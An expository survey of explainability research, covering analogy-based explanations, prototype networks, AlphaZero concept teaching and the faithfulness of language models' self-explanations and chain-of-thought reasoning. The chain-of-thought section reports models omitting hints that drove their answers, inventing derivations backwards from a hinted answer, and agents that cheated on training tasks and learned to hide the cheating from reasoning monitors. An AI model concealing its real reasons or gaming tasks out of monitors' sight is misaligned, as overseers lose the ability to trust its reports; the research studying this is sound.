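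Every score improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to reveal when a historical text was written or how the model might have solved a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer drops such information to make room for details that help the reconstructor more.

Bazzani and Mossing had the least success in using the explanations to identify what caused an answer. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one of the wrong options, and kept the cases where it answered wrongly. In half of these, Qwen answered correctly without the mark, so the mark had caused the mistake. In the other half, Qwen made the same mistake without it. A language model then had to use the explanations to tell the two kinds of case apart. Neither further training nor any of the changes to the method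 improved its performance much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in which natural language autoencoders were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. On this evidence, the explanations are better at revealing what information a model holds than at explaining why it gave a particular answer.

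## Explaining a learned pattern by analogy

A description such as "four-digit years" works because readers already know what a year is. If a network learns a pattern that nobody has a word for, an explainer can only compare it with something familiar. Some researchers show similar cases, such as another picture of a cardinal beside the one a classifier labelled "cardinal". Some map the whole pattern onto a domain that readers understand, as teachers do when they compare an electric current to water in a pipe. Others name an unfamiliar feature after the closest known concept, as language models often do when they label the features of a sparse autoencoder.

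People who see two similar pictures still have to work out which similarity matters. An analogy to a familiar domain also suggests relations that may not hold in the new one, and naming a feature after something familiar hides whatever is new about it.

### Which likenesses count

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using the physicists' comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls as her example. The positive analogy consists of what the two are known to share, such as motion and collisions. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as billiard balls having colours when molecules don't. The neutral analogy consists of the properties nobody has checked yet. Hesse thought the neutral part made analogies useful in research because it suggests what to test next. It can also mislead a reader who takes the analogy as a finished explanation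 and assumes that the unchecked likenesses hold.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy preserves relations, not surface likeness. Comparing an atom to the solar system works, to the extent that it does, because in both a heavy body attracts a lighter one, which therefore moves around it, even though the two differ in size, heat and colour. An orange looks more like the sun, but that resemblance explains nothing about either. Gentner also held that people prefer analogies whose relations form a connected system, such as an attraction that causes an orbit, to a list of separate matches.

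### An orbit as a ball on a spring

Suppose someone explains a planet's orbit by saying that the sun pulls on the planet as a spring pulls on a ball. The comparison looks good at first. A ball on an ideal spring, pushed sideways, travels around a closed ellipse, and so does a planet. In both cases the force points towards a fixed place, and the line from that place to the moving body sweeps out equal areas in equal times. But the two forces depend on the distance r in opposite ways:

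spring: F = k · r

gravity: F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here k is the stiffness of the spring. Newton worked out both cases in the *Principia*. The table compares them for an ellipse ten units long and eight units wide.

| | Ball on a spring | Planet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force at twice the distance | Twice as strong | A quarter as strong |
| Place the force points to | Centre of the ellipse | One focus |
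| Distance from that place | 4 to 5 | 2 to 8 |
| Where the force is strongest | At the farthest points | At the nearest point |
| Strongest force / weakest force | 1.25 | 16 |
| Time to complete an orbit four times as large | The same | Eight times as long |

The ball and the planet both move in ellipses, but under different laws of force. Someone who knows only that both paths are ellipses would place the law of force in Hesse's neutral analogy, then move it to the negative analogy after checking it. By Gentner's standard, the analogy preserves one relation (an attraction bends the path) but not the one that explains why this planet moves as it does. It would also lead a reader to conclude that a comet must always return to the sun, because a ball on an ideal spring always comes back however hard someone pushes it. In fact, a fast enough comet never returns.

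An analogy can also describe a predictor, and it then needs a separate check against what the predictor has learned. "It treats the planet like a ball on a spring" would be a faithful explanation of a network that had learned a force proportional to distance, even though it describes real planets badly. The orbit transformer that used 100 past positions might be better compared to someone extending a half-drawn curve.

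### This looks like that

Prototype networks build the comparison with similar cases into the predictor itself. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 and tested on photographs of birds. It turns each patch of a photograph into a list of activations and compares the list with stored prototypes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the score for one patch and one prototype as

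similarity = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) )

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. The network keeps the best score for each prototype and uses these scores to choose the species. Near the end of training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the activations of the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that users can see a real picture of it. The explanation then takes the form "this head looks like that head".

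*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that such explanations suit people because people reason by similarity, whereas most classifiers divide the data with boundaries and thresholds. ProtoPNet seems to have a second advantage because the comparison it displays is a real step in its calculation, although the network measures distances between activations while the user compares pictures.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a network can give high similarity scores to images that look different to people, and much lower scores to images that look almost the same. They added noise that people can't see to photographs of birds, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a high similarity score. It still classified all the altered pictures correctly. In a more realistic experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species,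 as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The trained network gave much lower similarity scores to uncompressed test pictures than to compressed versions of them, although the two versions look almost identical to people. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, which a user who saw two matching heads would have had no reason to suspect.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a network that classifies birds with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from pictures of cars.

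#### What people learn from the pictures

The largest user study is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered two prototype networks and two methods that highlight parts of a picture. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, they struggled to pick the correct one. In one case they were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues chose birds because few participants could identify them, and removed the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants' similarity ratings also differed from those of the prototype networks.

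*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study by Kim and colleagues for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hiding the networks' similarity scores and not following the steps by which the networks reach a decision. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. A ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, each with a source picture, a heat map, a score and a weight. The criticism may be right about what the study measured, but showing people the full explanations wouldn't obviously fix the problem.

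Part of the difficulty is that one picture can match another in many ways at once. As *This looks like what?* (2025) points out, users can't tell whether a similarity score reflects colour or shape. Showing several pictures for each prototype can help, because a red, a brown and a grey bird with the same beak rule out colour. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), users who saw several pictures were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet's explanations, which was not significantly better than guessing. In *DisParQ* (2026), participants tried to work out a model's reasoning from its prototypes. They were right 69% of the time with the new method and 60% and 52% with two others, all better than chance. So people learn more from newer prototypes, but they still misread many of them.

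Similar cases can also help explain networks that have no prototypes. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture correctly. Some also saw the picture's nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar activations in the classifier's lower layers, and this improved their predictions. But there were signs that the neighbours also changed how people themselves classified the picture, and a network's mistakes are harder to notice if its explanations lead people to share them.

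User studies are expensive, and some developers do without them. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two automatic scores that approximate human perception to measure how alike pictures and prototypes are, because human ratings weren't feasible. In another test, which doesn't depend on judging visual similarity, the researchers train the network only on broad categories and then check whether the prototypes it selects belong to the same hidden subcategory as the picture. Matching subcategories are good evidence that the network detects finer differences than its labels require, but not that a user would see them.

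### Chess concepts without a stated rule

People can sometimes learn from examples even when nobody can say what the examples have in common. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four current or former world chess champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person.

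The researchers began with the program's plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For each candidate concept, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the chosen continuation from rejected ones:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected continuation. The minimisation keeps most entries of v at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Any position where the same v favours the chosen plan counts as an example of the concept.

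To find the useful directions, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on each concept's examples and checked whether it improved on new ones. Before training, this student had to agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves, a requirement that alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from grandmasters' games could reproduce them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

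The human lessons had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts, with about four positions per concept in each phase. Nobody gave the players a name or rule for any concept, or any indication of which positions belonged together.

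| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

An answer counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

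Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 positions, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

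It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may just have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who constantly search for unusual ideas. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, examples of the concept worked better than randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. A group that studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests would show how much of the improvement depends on the concepts.

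#### Why the concepts have no names

One of the examples shows what a name for the concept would leave out. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing without the advanced pawn. In another example of the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board.

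Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. That description fits many good chess games, and nobody could use it to find the bishop move. They also calculated which known concepts are related to the new one, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are useful, but they identify the part of the concept that is already familiar. The researchers note that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas because it can use only existing words.

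Names borrowed from human concepts often fit. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. But a borrowed name can mislead when a feature matches the human concept in most positions and differs from it where AlphaZero plays better than people, because the name then leaves out what is new in the feature.

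Teaching by example avoids this problem but makes the explanation hard to check. Any reader can test a written rule on new positions, but a grandmaster's improved intuition can be tested only through that grandmaster. Even then, two players with the same score may have learned different things.

### Pairs that stand in the same relation

Prototypes compare single things. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, came closer to Gentner's idea by comparing pairs. Their method explains models that estimate how far apart two things are, such as two patients or two sentences. For a given pair, it searches a dataset for other pairs that are related in the same way. It chooses the pairs that minimise

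Σ (Dᵢ − D)² + λ₁ · Σ (1 − cos θᵢ) − λ₂ · diversity

where D is the model's distance for the pair to be explained and Dᵢ is its distance for the i-th analogous pair. The angle θᵢ measures the relation. An embedding turns each sentence into a point, and the step from one sentence to the other is an arrow. If the arrows for two pairs are parallel, θᵢ is zero and the method treats the relations as the same. This is the parallelogram theory of analogy, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends the theory with evidence from newer models.

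The diversity term makes the chosen pairs differ from one another. Suppose a model rates two patients as similar, and both have the same disease and similar incomes. Analogous pairs that share a disease but have very different incomes suggest that the rating depends on the disease rather than income. In Hesse's terms, the method enlarges the negative analogy so that the positive one stands out.

In one good example, two sentences about logging and fishing companies are nearly the same, but one also mentions a "dolphin scheme". The model gives them a distance of 0.19. The analogous pair, with a distance of 0.21, is two sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States, one of which adds that Singapore is a small city-state. In both pairs, one sentence repeats the other with some extra context.

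Other analogies are much looser. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", the model's distance is 0.38. The three analogies are a pair about playing hackysack and playing a keyboard (0.40), a pair about women running (0.19) and a pair about the rules of cricket (0.59). Their average is 0.39, almost the same as the model's distance, but the last two are far off and have little to do with swapping one instrument for another. The researchers measure fidelity by comparing such an average with the model's output, so a good score doesn't mean that every analogy is good.

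In the user study, 41 people, mostly with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, used explanations to guess whether the model would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. They did significantly better with the analogies, and with a method that highlights important words, than with three alternatives. The difference between the analogies and the highlighting was not significant. One of the three alternatives chose pairs using only the arrow's direction.

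Participants saw the model's distance for each analogous pair, and the method selects pairs whose distance is close to the right answer. Someone could therefore do well by copying the distances without understanding the analogies. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues report additional evidence that people used their own judgement. A cleaner test would have hidden these distances or compared the analogous pairs with unrelated pairs at the same distance.

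### Analogies for people without technical knowledge

A patient may not understand an explanation that refers to features of a skin lesion, even if it is correct. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) studied whether analogies can help laypeople make decisions with AI assistance. They used a skin cancer detection task and added analogies to explain how important each concept was. These analogies use a familiar domain to show how much a piece of evidence matters, but they don't explain how the network detects it.

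He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used analogies for an even narrower purpose, to convey how accurate a system is. Such an analogy might compare a system that is right 80% of the time to a weather forecast with the same record. It could help people decide how much to rely on the system without explaining why the system made a prediction.

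### Do language models preserve the relations?

A language model can write an analogy for almost anything in seconds, but its analogies don't necessarily preserve relations. Psychologists have used puzzles for several years to study whether they do. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on most of their analogy tasks, which included matrix patterns, letter strings, verbal analogies and short stories. In a typical letter puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", and the solver has to change "ijk" in the same way.

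Such puzzles are common in books and on the internet, so a model might have learned the answers or the usual tricks. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this with rearranged alphabets and with symbols that aren't letters. Suppose the alphabet begins d, k, a, p, m, t, and "dka" becomes "dkp". The rule is to replace the last symbol with the next one, so "apm" should become "apt". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "apn", and one who copies the last letter of the example will answer "app". The language models did significantly worse on even slightly altered alphabets, and people did better than all the models.

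This counterfactual test, like the one that checked whether a classifier was detecting wolves or snow, suggests that the models relied partly on familiar sequences. But tracking an unfamiliar alphabet is a separate skill, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model missed the relation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Analogies between stories are closer to the kind that explanations need. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark called ARN, which tests whether models can tell deep analogies between stories from superficial resemblance. Models did well when the analogous story also looked similar on the surface but struggled when it didn't. Larger models generally did better on story analogies, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*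 notes that the advantage shrank as the stories became longer. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also solved problems better when researchers first asked them to come up with a related example. According to *When Models Know More Than They Say*, it is still unclear whether such results reflect abstraction or sophisticated pattern-matching.

Preferring analogies based on surface likeness would be a serious fault in an explainer. The orbit and the motion of a weight on a spring look alike because both trace ellipses, and seeing the difference requires comparing their force laws.

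A language model that solved every puzzle might still write a false analogy for a network, because in the puzzles the experimenter supplies both sides of the comparison. To explain a network, the model has to choose the familiar side itself, and it needs information about which relations the network uses. If it has only a list of predicted positions, all on ellipses, the spring may be a sensible choice. Finding the missing relation requires experiments on the network, however well the model reasons by analogy.

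Few studies test this use directly. The studies of prototypes and analogous pairs retrieve real examples from a dataset, and the puzzles involve no predictor. The closest practice is to have a model that handles both pictures and text describe a prototype in words, for example as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. *This looks like what?* warns that such a description reflects what the describing model detects in the picture, which may not be what the prototype network uses.

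The counterfactual test would work here with little change. Suppose a network has learned Newton's law of gravity and the analogy compares it to a spring. An observer who had read the analogy would say that the network predicts twice the force when the distance doubles, when it actually predicts a quarter. That answer is eight times too large, and someone with no explanation might well have avoided the error.

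## Language models that explain their own predictions

People can ask a language model to explain its own prediction, and its reply is called a self-explanation. The explainers in earlier sections mostly had to work out how another network behaves. Here the same model makes the prediction and explains it, so people might expect its explanations to be much more accurate.

Mayne and colleagues test whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers, and they found a case where an explanation did not. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under the stated principle the car should still stay on course, but GPT-5.2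 chose to swerve into the men. All five observers, themselves language models, had read the explanation and wrongly predicted that it would choose to stay on course.

A rule such as "spare the women if the numbers are equal" fits both answers. GPT-5.2 may not follow this rule, because many other rules also fit both answers and the model answered each version only once. But the principle in its explanation fits only one of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

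### Why the answer and the explanation can differ

A language model writes one token at a time. If it answers first and explains afterwards, it makes two separate choices:

answer: drawn from P(answer | question)

explanation: drawn from P(explanation | question, answer)

While writing the explanation, the model can use activations left over from computing the answer, but it doesn't have to. Anyone who saw the question and the answer could write "the numbers are equal, so the car should not take active measures" without knowing how the model computed the answer.

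Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanations match how it reached its answers, because it rewards explanations that people find convincing. Suppose one model keeps the car on course to avoid intervening, and another does so to spare women. If both say they did it to avoid intervening, they earn the same reward, although only the first model's explanation is faithful. If the second model gave its real reason, raters would probably give it a lower score.

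### Rules that don't match the predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, studied simpler predictions, where researchers can plot the rule a model states. They used 20 small artificial datasets of points on a plane, with classes arranged in patterns such as two crescents, concentric rings or a checkerboard. For each dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 received 160 labelled points and 40 unlabelled ones. In a single reply, it had to label the 40 points, explain its rule in words and write the rule as a line of code. It had no tools, so it could not run the code to get its labels. The researchers later ran the code to plot the rule's boundary between classes.

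On six datasets, both the predictions and the rule matched the pattern in the data. On four, the predictions largely matched but the rule did not. On the other ten, neither did.

The four datasets with good predictions and a bad rule are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because a model that had followed its stated rule would have made different predictions. In two of the datasets, apart from some noise, a point belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its two coordinates is positive. A model could label most of these points correctly by copying the labels of nearby points. If it then wrote "class 1 if the first coordinate is positive", its rule would be right for only about half of the points.

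The other 16 results are harder to interpret because Garnelo and Czarnecki sorted the rules by whether they matched the data, not the model's predictions. On the ten datasets where both failed, a rule could still accurately describe the model's wrong predictions, and on the six where both succeeded, it could fit the data but misdescribe the model.

Another experiment in the study gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers gave the model 60 labelled points from each of the 20 patterns, had it label a grid of 400 new points, and compared its labels with those of 252 standard classifiers. The closest classifier, which tends to give nearby points the same label, matched the model on 91.6% of the grid points. Copying the label of the nearest labelled point matched it on 91.0%. If the model does something similar, "class 1 lies inside the circle" may describe the data correctly without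 describing how the model labels points. This evidence is only suggestive, because different methods can produce similar labels. On real tables with more columns, no classifier matched more than 64.8% of the model's predictions, so researchers don't have even a rough description of its method to compare with its explanations.

The counts of six, four and ten are rough. Garnelo and Czarnecki judged by eye whether a rule matched and ran the model once per dataset. Some of the patterns are also noisy, so even a good rule would misclassify some points.

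Their check for memorised data shows another way an explanation could go wrong. They took well-known datasets, removed every example of one class from the prompt, and asked Claude to label those examples. A method that learns only from the prompt can never output the missing class, and all eight standard classifiers scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for datasets of iris flowers and breast tumours. The columns had numbers instead of names, so Claude presumably recognised the data from its training text. It wasn't asked to explain these labels, but if it had given a rule about petal size, the explanation would have sounded convincing and left out the main reason.

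### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Everything the model has written becomes part of its input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't. But the reasoning can still leave out other causes of the answer.

The best-known early evidence comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's group rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong options but no mention of the pattern.

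Later experiments put a hint in the prompt that suggested an answer. Models usually chose that answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans (2025) got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 in their test, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had less training in reasoning. That training seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's two different scores suggest that the result depends heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model that omits the hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately.

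In some cases, though, the reasoning seems to be invented. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Their analysis of its activations indicated that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from 4.

#### The argument that reasoning text is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues build a general argument on such cases. They call reasoning text faithful only if it meets four conditions. Replacing any step with its opposite must change the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps and not on a hidden cause. The text must include all the important causes. Finally, the steps must meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic.

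The last condition seems out of place. A model that reasons badly can still describe its reasoning faithfully, much as the asthma rule faithfully described the program that produced it. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and say the condition isn't strict, yet they also count all four conditions as necessary. Their argument doesn't need the last one, since most of their examples fail one of the other three.

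They doubt that better training will fully solve the problem, because a transformer does many calculations in parallel while text presents one sequence of steps. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. People usually explain such sums this way, so training on human text would favour that explanation. The evidence about the model's real method is also uncertain, because it comes from circuit tracing, which did not reliably help in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with planted rules.

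A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanham and colleagues (2023) in which a model still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its reasoning about the square root of 144. The model didn't need the written step, but the step may still have contributed when it was there, just as one of two redundant groups of units can contribute to a network's output.

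Many researchers nevertheless rely on reasoning text. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. The researchers gave GPT-4o only excerpts, but they also checked by hand which papers belonged to these two fields.

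#### When the written steps do the work

Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, argue that reasoning text is more informative on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, the text is part of the computation. A model that needs several steps to plan something harmful may therefore reveal the plan. In experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), the reasoning of AI agents revealed that they were cheating on their training tasks. But when the researchers also rewarded the agents for reasoning that looked innocent, the agents learned to cheat without writing about it.

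A model may answer better after writing more text even if the content of that text doesn't matter. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that writing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering let models solve some problems they had previously failed. The extra tokens let the models do more computation. To find out whether the written steps matter for a particular task, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Even then, the answer may change only because the edited text is unnatural and disrupts the model.

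Barez and colleagues end up defending a position more moderate than their title. They accept that reasoning text can be useful, and even part of an explanation, if researchers check it by other means, but they object to treating it as sufficient without such checks.

### What observers can learn from self-explanations

An explanation that leaves out a cause can still contain useful information, and Mayne and colleagues measured how much. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For every model, self-explanations helped observers predict its answers, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removing 11% to 36.5% of their errors. The conclusion was the same when observers read a model's reasoning text instead of the explanation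 it wrote for users.

This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative. But even the best ones left almost two thirds of the errors in place, and some misled the observers. Explanations that misled all five observers were about twice as common for the smallest Qwen 3 model as for GPT-5.2. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

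Mayne and colleagues also tested whether explanations mislead more about some attributes than others. For questions about whether a person earns more than $50,000, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all the observers when the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect, although the dilemma about men and women might suggest that explanations mislead mainly about such sensitive attributes. The researchers conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the attributes that matter most, and are not generally covering up a bias.

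Mayne and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the explanation. When another model had given the same answer, they had that model explain it. Observers predicted the original model's behaviour better from its own explanation than from the other model's, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Another interpretation assumes less. A model that tends to give weight to a patient's age may also tend to write about age. Its explanations would then help observers even if it used no information about how it had computed the particular answer.

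The same doubt applies to the gain in general, because an explanation can help people predict a model by revealing its typical opinions without describing how it reached an answer. Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a similar test but explicitly does not claim that a useful explanation is faithful.

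#### A test with people

Hong and Roth had 28 student volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct guesses out of 700 (100 questions of each of seven types), which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

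Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but they could also distract. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and therefore expected GPT-4 to judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead someone to change a correct guess to a wrong one.

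The gains look far larger when language models do the guessing. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. In one condition, most of GPT-3.5's gain came from guessing more often. It guessed on 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%.

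The human result is therefore weak evidence that self-explanations help, and it concerns an old model. It is a reason not to assume that people benefit from them as much as language models do. But it doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested newer models on different questions and made their observers choose an answer every time.

### Training models to describe their own internals

If models give unfaithful explanations partly because training doesn't reward faithful ones, rewarding faithful ones might help. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). They used existing research methods to measure facts about a model, then trained a copy of the model to state those facts in words. The original model stayed fixed, so the explainer is a modified copy of the model it explains.

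They trained explainers on three kinds of question, each with its own source of correct answers.

| Question | Source of the correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| What text activates this feature? | Labels on Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models |
| How would the output change if activations from another input replaced the current ones? | The output after making the replacement |
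| How would the answer change without the hint in the prompt? | The model's answer without the hint |

For the first question, Li and colleagues inserted a feature into the explainer's input in place of a token's embedding, much as natural language autoencoders do with activations. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. After training on some features, each explainer described others it had not seen, and another language model compared these descriptions with the labels. The explainers also described complete lists of activations, which were absent from their training. These have no labels, so Li and colleagues rated the descriptions by their simulation score, multiplied by 100.

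| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with labels, 0–100 | Simulation score on complete activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
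| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained itself better than the larger model or the unrelated one did, especially on complete activations. Li and colleagues call this privileged access too. However, two close relatives matched its labels equally well, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better when its own activations resemble those of the model it describes. Consistent with this, the 70B model scored only 12.6 on complete activations until the researchers trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. The advantage seems to come more from similar internal representations than from self-knowledge.

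With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower. Learning from so little data is still a practical advantage, because it could save a lot of work labelling features.

For the other two questions, Qwen3-8B was the model being explained. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact effect of replacing activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. For removing a hint, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. This fits the earlier findings that models rarely acknowledge hints. The trained copy's higher accuracy suggests that suitable training can correct the failure, at least for hints of a familiar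 form.

#### What the correct answers leave out

The feature labels are a weak standard, because language models wrote them. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the explainer's description got the lowest possible rating. In about 44% of these, the label was wrong or ambiguous, while the explainer was clearly wrong in only about 27%. For example, one feature activates on phrases such as "rather than", but its label was about technical terms for computational processes. The explainer correctly described the feature as activating on phrases that signal comparisons or contrasts.

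An explainer can improve on the labels it learned from, which is encouraging. But its real accuracy is hard to determine against a flawed standard. Like the GPT-2 neuron descriptions, these labels don't cover effects on the output.

The other two questions have much firmer answers, because the researchers ran the model and recorded what happened. The answers are narrow, though. A correct prediction such as "Removing the hint would change the answer to C" doesn't describe how the model weighed the hint against the question. The trained copy of Qwen can also make that prediction by answering the question itself while ignoring the hint, since its answer will often match the original's. This works less well for Llama, which would often answer differently. The copy's advantage may therefore come from often giving the same answers as Qwen, without any information about how Qwen computes them.

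More generally, this kind of training can only teach a model to report what researchers already know how to measure. It can make such reports easier to produce and read, but it offers no way to check claims about processes that no existing method can detect. Li and colleagues recommend that, when the stakes are high, people always check these reports with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model's internals or on altered inputs.

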